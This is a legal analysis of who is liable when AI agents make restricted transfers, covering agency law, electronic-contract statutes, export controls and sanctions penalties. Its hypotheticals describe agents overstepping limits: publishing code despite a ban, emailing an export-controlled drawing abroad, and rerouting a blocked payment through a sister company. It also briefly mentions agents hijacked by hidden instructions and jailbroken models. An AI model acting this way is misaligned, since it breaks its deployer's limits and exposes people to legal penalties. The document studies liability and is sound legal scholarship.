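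**An employer is liable for torts** (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an act falls outside that scope only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so disobedience alone does not put an act outside it. Courts have applied similar reasoning to some statutory offences. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though the agent's managers had told him not to take part in the boycott.

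This last doctrine would attribute nearly all of an AI agent's acts to its deployer. An employee may steal for personal gain, but an AI agent's surprising actions are usually attempts to finish the task. The clearest exception is an agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions, since its acts then serve the attacker.

The employee analogy and the instrument view also differ on who is liable. If the agent is like an employee, the engineering firm is liable for its acts, but the manager may not be, because a supervisor does not employ the people they supervise. If the agent is an instrument, the email looks more like the manager's own act, and the firm is liable because it employs the manager.

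Neither view clearly accounts for the developer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, who calls developers "shadow principals". For example, a developer can configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, and the user may never find out. Lee argues that agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain duties on shadow principals.

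### Electronic agents in contract law

Contract law dealt with unsupervised software decades ago, without deciding whether it is a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, is now law in almost every US state. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. The official comments describe this as a tool, despite the name.

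Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Under section 9, an electronic message or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, for instance by showing that a password system worked properly. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The drafters foresaw software that learns and rewrites its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to it.

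The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule, but it protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person bound. It therefore leaves attribution to other law. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX), that under both statutes the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent, provided the software acted within its authorised scope. On their reading, the parties can still dispute what the agent was allowed to do.

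The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with surprising behaviour more explicitly. The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation, and it has no force until a country enacts it. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action by the system is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

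The other party may not rely on a system's action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 pumps for a business that has never bought more than 12. A regular supplier that knows this history probably cannot insist on the sale, while a new supplier with no reason for suspicion probably can. In both cases the order is still the buyer's act, and the rule limits only the seller's ability to rely on it.

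These laws determine which contracting party bears a loss, but they do not govern government penalties. In the payments case, UETA would help the photo editor show that the retailer had agreed to pay, but sanctions law forbids the payment even if the contract is valid. Still, legislatures have been willing to treat an act that nobody reviewed as the act of the person who set the software running.

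### Rulings on chatbots, screening software and AI agents

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known rejection of the idea that software is legally responsible for its own acts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 to buy a full-fare ticket to a grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required the request before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed, finding the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

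The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not hold that a company is automatically liable for whatever its software does. Lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker add in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) that the decision does not bind US courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute.

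*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to a company, Workday, rather than to the software it sells for screening job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday for discrimination after employers using its system had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the main claims. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent under federal discrimination law because they had allegedly delegated to it a traditional hiring function, rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she extended it to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

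The 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if proved, could support a claim. Its reasoning could still matter to a vendor whose product makes decisions for customers, because it gives plaintiffs a way to sue the vendor directly. It does not excuse the employer, since principals are generally liable for the acts of agents to whom they delegate their own functions.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* produced the 2026 ruling closest to the question of whether an AI agent's acts are its user's acts. Perplexity's browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, a federal district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, reasoning that a user's consent could not replace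 Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court explained that when a user gives the Assistant a task on Amazon.com, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The court reached the same result under California's broader computer access law. It left the ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

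The Ninth Circuit came close to saying outright that an AI agent's act is its user's act, but its ruling should be read narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was deciding a new question under one statute, on the facts presented. One of those facts was that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the court concludes from this that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently, because it needs direction from the user and from Perplexity. The panel also emphasised that users reached Amazon through their own computers, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

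An agent that runs overnight on a rented server and does something its user never asked for differs on both points, and the court had no reason to decide whose act that would be.

### "The agent exceeded its instructions, so the act was not mine"

A deployer whose agent has made a restricted transfer will probably try some version of this argument. It has four premises:

1. The deployer set limits on what the agent could do.
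2. The agent's act fell outside those limits.
3. An act outside an agent's limits does not count as its principal's act.
4. The law on the transfer reaches only acts that count as the deployer's in this sense.

The retailer in the payments case can't satisfy the second premise, because its agent did exactly what the finance director asked. The argument is more promising for the engineering firm and the camera maker.

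**Whether the deployer really set a limit** depends on more than its written instructions. The camera maker banned publishing but left the agent's account able to do it. A company might reasonably trust a human employee to obey such a rule, but with software it can often make the forbidden act impossible. Desai and Riedl argue that the interfaces through which software uses other services (APIs) can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a human one. A deployer that relied on a sentence in a prompt when it could have removed the permission will have trouble claiming it set a serious limit.

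**Whether the act fell outside the limits** is often debatable, because people give agents broad goals. Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who gives a mandate such as "negotiate the best available terms" bears the risk of how the agent uses that discretion, and that greater autonomy strengthens the case for attributing the agent's acts to the principal. Allowing a firm to disown a commitment because "the AI went too far" would be unfair to whoever relied on it.

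They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server program while the researchers introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials the agent often changed its methods but never its goal. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault occurred together, because small fixes no longer worked and it had to try a new approach, such as another programming language. In the second, pairs of agents reached agreement in all 100 software licence negotiations and invented budget ceilings and costs that were not in their instructions.

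This resembles the publication case, where the agent met an obstacle and found a way around it that no person had considered. Since this behaviour is now well known, a deployer can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable. But neither experiment tested how often agents break an explicit ban. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human steering, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures.

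The weakest part of the argument is the rule that an act outside an agent's limits is legally attributable to someone other than the principal. This is roughly true of actual authority, but apparent authority and employers' liability exist partly to hold principals responsible for acts they did not authorise. A court can also order a human agent who exceeds their authority to pay. If an AI agent's act is not attributable to its deployer, there may be nobody to hold liable.

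Gervais and Nay try to prevent this result by separating status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (whose act the law takes it to be) and governance (liability rules, regulation and insurance). An AI agent's acts can have legal consequences for the people behind it even if the agent has no legal status. In their phrase, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". They propose five factors for when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design invites reliance, how hard it is to explain, and the setting in which it operates. Lee and colleagues find the factors useful for organising a case but caution that no court has adopted them as a test. They advise defendants to show how they limited and supervised the agent, which should persuade a court more than pointing to its autonomy.

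In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) rejects as "technological exceptionalism" the assumption that autonomy creates a special liability gap. He argues that AI agents largely resemble ordinary products, and that developers should bear much of the liability because they can usually prevent defects most cheaply. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he adds that users should be liable for harm when they understood an agent's limits and used it recklessly anyway, and that their responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice.

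Herbosch does think the law needs adjusting. It can be hard to prove that careless development caused a particular failure, so he suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. If careful testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $100,000 loss, the victim would recover $40,000. He would also treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which developers are liable even if they were not at fault.

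His argument is persuasive for private claims, but it applies only partly to restricted transfers. Tort law compensates victims, and the Shenzhen email may have no identifiable victim. He also limited the longer article to "weak" AI that performs specific, targeted tasks, and accepted that more capable systems may require courts to examine the agent's own behaviour more closely. Agents now take on much longer and broader tasks, so that qualification matters more than it did in 2025.

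Export and sanctions law determines whether liability for the transfer depends on agency at all. If a statute penalises whoever exports or causes an export, a deployer can be liable without anyone deciding whether the AI agent was legally its agent.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars one version of this argument. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers developers, deployers and users, but it is less clear that it covers a host that only carried an agent's messages.

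The ban on the autonomy defence is narrow. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and show that somebody else was partly at fault. Business groups had worried that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text expressly preserves evidence of causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, so the law probably changed few outcomes, though it does stop defendants from spending money on the argument.

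AB 316 would almost certainly not matter in a federal export or sanctions case. The Commerce Department and OFAC impose penalties under federal statutes and do not have to show that they were harmed as plaintiffs. A state legislature also cannot decide which defences are available against a federal penalty. A deployer could still argue to OFAC that its agent acted alone, and OFAC would assess that argument under federal law.

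If the online retailer pays OFAC's penalty and then sues its software vendor under California law, the statute would prevent the vendor from defending itself by claiming that the agent paid the wallet autonomously. The vendor could still argue that the retailer should have checked a public list of addresses. The same would generally be true in federal court, because federal courts apply state law to state claims.

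### The drawing with and without an instruction

The manager in the drawing case gave no instruction about drawings. Suppose in a second version the firm's standing instructions to the agent include "never send drawings outside the firm".

| | No instruction | "Never send drawings" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Likely for the five other shops if they are in the US, doubtful for Shenzhen | None for any shop |
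| Apparent authority | Likely, if the Shenzhen shop sues the firm | The same, unless the shop knew of the ban |
| Ratification | Only if the firm adopts the email knowing the facts | The same |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | Yes | Very probably |
| Agent as an instrument | Act of the manager or the firm | Probably the same |

The instruction matters most to actual authority, but even without it, the firm has a decent argument that the agent lacked authority to email the drawing to Shenzhen. The agent had opened the file, and a sensible assistant who read the export-control notice on the drawing would have asked the manager before sending it to China. Without the notice, the email would look like an ordinary step in getting a quote, and the firm would find it much harder to disown.

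The instruction makes little difference to the employer's liability. The agent was doing the work the manager gave it, and it sent the email to get a price for the firm. As in the Hilton case, the employer had forbidden the act, but the act still served the employer's business. The deployer would need to show something closer to a hijacking for the email to fall outside the job.

If the agent had also ordered 500 parts from the Shenzhen shop, whether the firm was bound by the order would depend partly on what the shop knew. Under the UNCITRAL rule, the firm could argue that it could not reasonably have expected such an order, especially if it had banned the agent from sending drawings. It would also have to show that the shop knew or should have known that the firm did not expect the order. The notice on the drawing would help, since an export-controlled file from a US firm gave the shop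 some reason to suspect a mistake. Even if the firm avoided the contract, the export would still have taken place.

The instruction may be more useful as evidence that the firm tried to prevent the transfer, which could reduce a penalty or help rebut a claim that the firm meant to break the law. It could also hurt the firm, because it shows that the firm had considered the risk and still left the agent able to attach any file to any email.

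The camera maker's position is reversed, because it may want the agent's act to be its own, so that the code counts as published by its owner. The instrument view supports this, since it would treat the posting as the engineer's or the company's act, but actual authority doesn't, because the company had forbidden publication. The company could try to ratify the posting, but its engineer deleted the copy the next morning, which looks like a rejection. If the company tells the Commerce Department that it published the module itself, it will have trouble telling a customer whose confidential code was in the module that the agent acted on its own.

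## Which party counts as the exporter or the sanctions violator

Export and sanctions rules define their own roles for the people behind a transfer, regardless of whether software can be an agent at common law. For the email to Shenzhen, the Commerce Department would look for whoever had the power to send the drawing abroad, and then for anyone else who took part. Officials can pursue more than one of these parties.

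### Exporters, principal parties and forwarding agents

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) glossary for the EAR, *Definitions of Terms*, defines "person" much as the ITAR does. The definition doesn't include software, so an AI agent can't be the exporter of anything it sends.

The exporter is the person in the United States who has a principal party's authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item out of the country. A principal party in interest is someone who gets the primary benefit of the transaction, in money or otherwise, and is usually the seller or the buyer. The Ohio engineering firm wasn't selling anything when its agent emailed the drawing, but it stood to gain from getting a price. It also controlled the mailbox and the design folder. That makes the firm the natural exporter. Nobody at the firm chose the Shenzhen shop, but the definition depends on who had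 authority over the sending, whether or not they used it.

A forwarding agent, such as a freight company, is a person in the United States whom a principal party authorises to carry out the steps of an export. This is the closest role in the EAR to that of an AI agent, though BIS cannot fine an AI agent as it can a freight company. Under BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, everyone who participates in a transaction must comply with the EAR, and delegating or redelegating a task does not in itself relieve anyone of that duty. BIS's *Freight Forwarder Guidance* places responsibility on all persons with "information, authority or functions" relevant to the export, which can include a forwarder who relies on a client's instructions.

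In a routed export transaction, a foreign buyer authorises a US agent to arrange the export. The agent becomes the exporter only if the buyer first accepts, in writing, responsibility for determining whether the export needs a licence and for getting one. The Ohio firm can't use this rule because the Shenzhen shop had not agreed to anything before the drawing arrived.

The ITAR don't define "exporter". Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, writing in Just Security, read the regulations as assuming that the exporter is the person who controls and carries out the export.

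For electronic transfers, the EU's dual-use regulation treats whoever decides to make the transfer as the exporter. This definition is hard to apply to an AI agent. If a firm in Munich had sent the drawing the way the Ohio firm did, nobody there would have decided to send it to China. Perhaps the relevant decision is the earlier one to let an agent email suppliers. National authorities will probably prefer this reading, because otherwise the transfer would have no exporter.

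A person can also break the EAR without being the exporter. Section 764.2 forbids causing, aiding, inducing, permitting or approving a violation. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that BIS reached a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a foundry on a US restricted list. It also warns that enforcement risk now extends to freight forwarders, banks and data centre operators.

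### US persons, causing and facilitating

Most US sanctions prohibitions apply to a "US person" rather than to an exporter. Executive Order 14024 defines a US person as a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States, such as a French consultant working in Ohio. The Iran and Cuba programmes also cover foreign companies that US persons own or control.

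Foreigners mostly become liable by causing a violation, which the emergency powers statute forbids. In 2017 the Singapore company CSE Global and its subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million. The subsidiary had paid suppliers on Iranian projects in US dollars from a Singapore bank account. The payments passed through US banks, which unknowingly provided services to Iran. According to OFAC, the banks had broken the rules too, but the settlement was with the companies that caused them to do so. An AI agent could easily repeat this mistake. If a foreign company asks its agent to find the cheapest way to pay an Iranian supplier, and the agent chooses a route through New York, the company has probably caused a violation, even if no one there thought about US law.

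Under the Iran programme and several others, a US person may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for a US person. The Iran regulations give the example of referring a purchase order to a foreign company because the US company can't legally fill it. If a US firm's AI purchasing agent finds that its payment tool rejects an Iranian supplier and passes the order to the firm's sister company in Dubai, the firm has probably violated this rule, even though the agent was working around an obstacle, as coding agents do when a build fails.

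### The host and the cloud computing opinions

In its first advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company that rents out computing power for storing data and running programs isn't exporting, because it ships nothing to the user. If the user exports data held on the service, the provider still isn't the exporter, because the user gets the primary benefit and is the principal party in interest. DeButts (2014), writing on a technology law blog, reads the opinion as covering any transfer that the user initiates.

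An exporter must be in the United States, and BIS assumed that the user was abroad, so it concluded that the user couldn't be the exporter either. Nobody was the exporter in that case, although a foreign user can still violate the EAR. By the same reasoning, a user in Ohio is the exporter.

In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS said that a provider whose foreign network staff might see customers' controlled files isn't an exporter and so makes no deemed export. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export, whether or not the person giving it is an exporter in the ordinary sense. He also pointed out that BIS had not addressed the customer's liability for using such a service. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) concluded that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user.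 Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm, noted that BIS was the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing, so a company that hosts ITAR data can't simply rely on these opinions.

Even under the BIS opinions, the EAR's restrictions on knowingly supporting weapons work still apply to a provider, and it may need a separate OFAC licence to serve some customers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that the opinions are specific to their facts. In the 2009 opinion, customers ran "pre-determined programs" and the provider could not see what they ran. BIS warned that any deviation from these facts might change the result.

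An email provider that carries the drawing to Shenzhen still fits the opinion. A company that hosts the model fits it much less well. Its software read the drawing, found the six machine shops and wrote the emails, so the company did more than supply computing power. The manager asked only for quotes, so it's also hard to say that the manager initiated the email to Shenzhen.

The company that hosts the model probably still isn't the exporter. The Ohio firm wanted the quote and supplied the file, the mailbox and the goal, and the model used the firm's permissions when it chose the recipient. But because the model made that choice, the host can no longer argue that it had nothing to do with the export. It starts to look like a freight forwarder that picks the consignee as well as the route, and BIS could say that it had relevant information and functions. The host's best reply is that none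 of its staff saw the drawing, whereas people at a freight company handle the paperwork.

Hosts with foreign customers may face a greater risk. BIS's 2009 answer does not cover a provider that acts as the agent of a foreign principal party in a routed transaction. A service that promises to act on the customer's behalf comes much closer to that role than one that only rents out storage. If a German company tells such a service, hosted in Virginia, to send controlled technology to Brazil, BIS could argue that the host is the German company's US agent and therefore the exporter. The routed transaction rules require written authorisation, and it isn't clear that standard terms of service would be enough.

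Newer rules mostly concern access to computing power. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, aimed at customers who use data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes it as covering certain foreign data centre activities. The rule affects who may use the chips and seems to leave the 2009 answer about customers' files in place. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January, would go further and could cover any item subject to the EAR. It was awaiting action in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins.

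### The developer that runs its own model

Researchers at the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security that a company that both builds and runs a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, is the exporter of what the model generates. Suppose a user in China prompts an American model and receives controlled technical data. The user can't be the exporter, because the user is the recipient whose access makes the transfer an export. The company gave the user access, and it decides whether to screen users and which answers to block. The researchers therefore conclude that the company has the authority to determine and control the export, even if its control is imperfect. They add that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company, since civil liability doesn't depend on fault.

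One objection comes from BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers use online without downloading it. In that opinion, the foreign user sends data to a US server and "causes its processed data to be transmitted back". If the user causes the transmission, the company is arguably not the sender. But BIS added that there might be an export of technology in this situation, and did not name the exporter. It was also describing customers who get their own data back, whereas a model can supply a design that the user never had.

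The definition of a principal party raises another difficulty. In 2009 BIS treated the user of a cloud service as the party with the primary benefit, and a foreign engineer who obtains a radar design surely benefits more than a developer that earns a few cents for the answer. But the developer is still the seller, and under BIS's glossary the principal parties are usually the seller and the buyer. Of the two, only the developer is in the United States. The researchers seem to have the better argument on this point.

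Control is harder because working out whether an answer is export-controlled can take an expert hours, and the developer often can't verify who is asking or from where. The researchers accept this and want the government to set more flexible expectations for less sensitive technology. But difficulty in complying doesn't show that somebody else is the exporter, just as a manufacturer with badly labelled stock is still responsible for what it ships.

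Commerce's June letter gives the argument some support, because it placed the licence requirement on Anthropic, not its customers. Mayer Brown describes a broad reading, under which any AI service with foreign users might need licences, and a narrower one, under which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive capabilities. Commerce withdrew the letter, so neither reading is binding now.

The argument doesn't extend easily to the Ohio firm, because the agent's developer delivered its work to an American customer, and the file went to China from that customer's mailbox. The researchers also exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from their analysis. The publisher of such a model can't screen users or stop an individual answer, so it is hard to see how it controls any particular export.

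### Who controlled, who could have known, who benefited

In the payments case, the deployer is by far the most likely target. Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to examine control, knowledge and benefit, and to put the deployer "first in line" if it funds the wallet, sets the agent's objectives or spending limits, or benefits from the payment. The retailer did all of these things.

Their definition of knowledge includes what a party could have found out. They would ask who had, or could have had, access to internet addresses, customer identification records, screening results and risk data about the wallet. The supplier's wallet address was on OFAC's public list, so the retailer, its software vendor and the wallet provider could all have found it.

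Enzer and colleagues see a risk of liability for a wallet provider that holds customers' funds, signs transactions, applies policy controls or fails to run screening that could have stopped the transfer. A company that only publishes wallet software and never holds the keys is in a safer position. They would treat a stablecoin issuer as potentially liable if it can freeze or blacklist tokens. Payment protocol operators face more risk if they can still intervene in transactions than if nobody can change the code.

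The test is a forecast by experienced lawyers, two of them former federal prosecutors, and OFAC hasn't adopted it as a rule for AI agents. It is probably more useful for predicting whom OFAC will pursue than for determining who broke the law. A US bank that processes a payment to a blocked person has made a prohibited dealing even if it didn't know the person was blocked and earned nothing from the payment. OFAC may use its enforcement discretion and never penalise the bank.

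The finance director is also a US person and could be personally liable for authorising the payments. Export law can likewise cover both employee and employer. When an engineer emails a controlled drawing abroad, a Just Security article describes the exporter as the engineer "(or their employer)". In most cases the authorities would probably pursue the employer, which can pay more and was supposed to have a compliance programme. They would have more reason to pursue an employee who hid what the agent was doing.

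### The drawing under three arrangements

The engineering firm's position depends less on how it obtained the agent than its lawyers might hope.

If the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the firm is the exporter and almost nobody else shares the blame. The model's publisher didn't see the drawing and had no part in sending it. The email provider only carried the message. The manager who asked for quotes is the only other person with a real connection to the export, but the case against the manager is weak because the manager neither knew about the email nor approved it.

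If the firm instead rents the agent from a vendor that hosts the model, the firm is still the exporter, because it still holds the authority over its drawings and wants the quote. But the vendor's system opened a file marked as export-controlled and sent it to China, so BIS has a plausible case that the vendor participated in or aided the export. The vendor would cite the 2009 opinion and argue that it supplied a service the customer directed. A contract can decide which company bears the cost of a penalty, but under BIS's rules on delegation the firm can't hand its own responsibility to the vendor. If the vendor runs the model outside the United States, sending it the files may be a second export, and the firm would be the obvious exporter there too, since it chose to send them to that vendor.

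In the third arrangement, the manager signs up for a consumer agent with a personal account and uploads the drawing without telling the firm. The manager is both user and deployer. The firm didn't choose the vendor, set the permissions or keep any logs, so control points to the manager and perhaps the vendor. Benefit still points to the firm, which wanted the part. Because the manager's job was to get quotes, BIS would probably say the manager used the firm's authority with an unapproved tool, much as if the manager had sent the drawing from a private email address. The firm could be penalised as the exporter, and the manager could also be liable for the same email. If the manager wanted the part for a side business, the firm got no benefit and gave no authority, so the manager would be the exporter and the firm would look more like the victim of a theft.

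### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents. In a June 2026 essay for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability rules still assume one agent with one principal. When several agents work together, a coordinating agent splits up the user's request and passes the pieces to specialist agents, often built by other companies. It picks the specialists while it works, so no human chooses the combination. She concludes that this breaks the chain of authorisation, because employers' liability needs a principal who authorised the act. A deployer may not know which agents took part. Victims could sue several developers together, but they would have to show what each contributed, and most systems don't record what passes between agents.

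She also observes that California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't specify which company in a chain it applies to. This point is weaker than her point about evidence, because the wording seems broad enough to cover every company in the chain.

Export law is easier to apply to a chain of agents than tort law is. Suppose the Ohio firm's agent gives the job to a sourcing agent run by a second US company, which passes the drawing to a third company's agent for conversion to metric units. The third agent redraws the part, leaves out the export-control notice and emails the result to Shenzhen. The firm remains responsible because delegating a job, even repeatedly, relieves nobody of responsibility. The second company took part in the transfer and had a file with the notice on it. The third sent the email and, like a freight forwarder, can be responsible even though it relied on information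 from others. BIS could penalise all three without dividing the fault between them, as a court might have to do in a claim for damages.

Poor records would still matter, because BIS would treat a company that ignored the notice more harshly than one that never saw it. If the agents did not log what they passed on, the third company may be unable to prove that its copy arrived without the notice. Srinivasan proposes mandatory logging at every handoff, which would help an innocent company here as much as it would help a victim in her cases.

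When the chain crosses an intermediate border, one violation can become two. If the sourcing company is Canadian, the Ohio firm exports the drawing to Canada when its agent hands over the file, and that export may not need a licence. The Canadian company then re-exports the drawing to China, and that transfer does need one. The Canadian company is the main target for the second transfer, though BIS could accuse the Ohio firm of causing it if the firm's instructions made it likely that Chinese shops would be approached.

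Sanctions law forbids indirect dealings, so similar logic applies to chains of payments. If the retailer's agent hires a London marketing firm, and that firm's agent pays the blocked photo editor, the retailer has probably paid a blocked person through an intermediary. The London firm isn't a US person, but it has probably caused the retailer to violate sanctions, and a US bank too if the firm paid in dollars through New York.

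Srinivasan suggests three ways for legislators to allocate liability within a chain. They could make each company liable for the whole loss, make each pay according to its fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. The presumption might suit accident victims, who need someone to sue, but it would work badly for restricted transfers. The developer may know nothing about the drawing, while the company that deployed the agent had the file and the notice and could have kept both out of the chain.

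## Civil penalties without fault

Once an authority has identified the exporter or US person behind a transfer, it usually doesn't have to prove fault, knowledge or intent, because civil penalties for export and sanctions violations rest on strict liability. In the payments case, OFAC would have to prove that the online retailer is a US person, that it made the payments and that a blocked person owned the wallet. The finance director's good faith would not be a defence, though it would affect the size of the penalty.

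Under a negligence rule, by contrast, liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Suppose the retailer had screened every payment, but its screening vendor had loaded an old copy of OFAC's list. Few people would call the retailer careless, yet it would still have broken the rules. In 2023, a vendor's error kept Bank of America's watchlist out of date for about five weeks, Mr. Sanctions reports, and the bank processed six transactions worth $100,828 for listed entities. OFAC included them in the bank's October 2026 settlement.

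Strict liability in tort, such as a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, compensates a victim, so the award roughly matches the loss. OFAC can impose a penalty for each violation even when no one was harmed, so a retailer that paid a fair price for good photo editing could owe many times what it spent.

### The legal basis in the US, the UK and the EU

US sanctions regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow a civil penalty against "any person who violates" a prohibition, but reserve criminal penalties for a person who "willfully" commits a violation. OFAC therefore reads the civil provision as not requiring willfulness. The export control statute has the same structure, and a court had already read an earlier export law this way. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Commerce Department could impose a civil penalty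 without proving that the exporter knew of the violation.

Strict liability does not cover every prohibition, because some contain their own knowledge test. The Iran regulations, for example, forbid sending goods to a third country if the sender knows or has reason to know that they are meant for Iran. If an agent sells software to a Dubai distributor that resells it in Tehran, OFAC has to show that the seller at least had reason to know the software was meant for Iran.

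A violator can also argue that it had no fair notice of what the rule meant. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas threw out a $2 million penalty against Exxon because OFAC had not given fair notice of how it interpreted the Russia rules. This defense could help a deployer on an unsettled question, such as whether a foreign company's software can receive a deemed export. It would do little for the retailer, since the ban on paying a listed wallet is clear.

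Parliament introduced strict liability for civil penalties in the UK for sanctions breaches from June 15, 2022. Until then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) could fine someone only if they knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were in breach. Parliament also let OFSI publish the details of a breach without imposing a fine. OFSI first used that power in 2023, against the payments company Wise, which had restricted an account after a possible sanctions match but left the debit card working, and someone withdrew £250.

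Most of the EU still requires some fault. The EU's Russia regulations protect people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would break the rules. National authorities impose the penalties, and their laws differ. German law generally requires intent or negligence for an administrative fine, and a company's liability usually depends on a manager's offence or a failure of supervision. In the Netherlands, a violation without intent is still a minor offence, but the defendant can escape punishment by showing a complete absence of blame. A retailer in Munich could therefore defend itself by proving that it had screened its agent's payments properly, but it would have no such defence if, like the American retailer, it had checked nothing.

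### How OFAC sets a penalty

The method comes from OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), an appendix to part 501 of its regulations. In September 2026 OFAC gathered its penalty procedures into a new part 505. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the change as a record of existing practice, and the appendix still governs the arithmetic. OFAC works through five steps:

1. It counts the violations and works out the value of each transaction.
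2. It decides whether the case is egregious, meaning particularly serious.
3. It checks whether the violator reported the conduct voluntarily.
4. It uses those two answers to find a base penalty.
5. It raises or lowers the base using a list of general factors.

In the second step, OFAC gives most weight to whether the conduct was willful or reckless and whether the violator knew about it, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the violator's characteristics, such as size and commercial experience. An honest mistake can therefore be expensive if OFAC thinks the company took no care at all.

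The third step poses a risk for companies that use agents, because a report generally earns no credit if OFAC or another agency already knows about the violation or a substantially similar one. The company also loses credit if a third party blocks a related payment and has to report it. If the wallet provider stopped the retailer's 401st payment and told OFAC, the retailer could lose credit for the 400 before it.

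In an egregious case, the base penalty is the statutory maximum, or half of it if the violator disclosed the violation. For most sanctions programmes, the maximum is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the $377,700 figure in January 2025. It still applies because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation data needed for a 2026 adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*).

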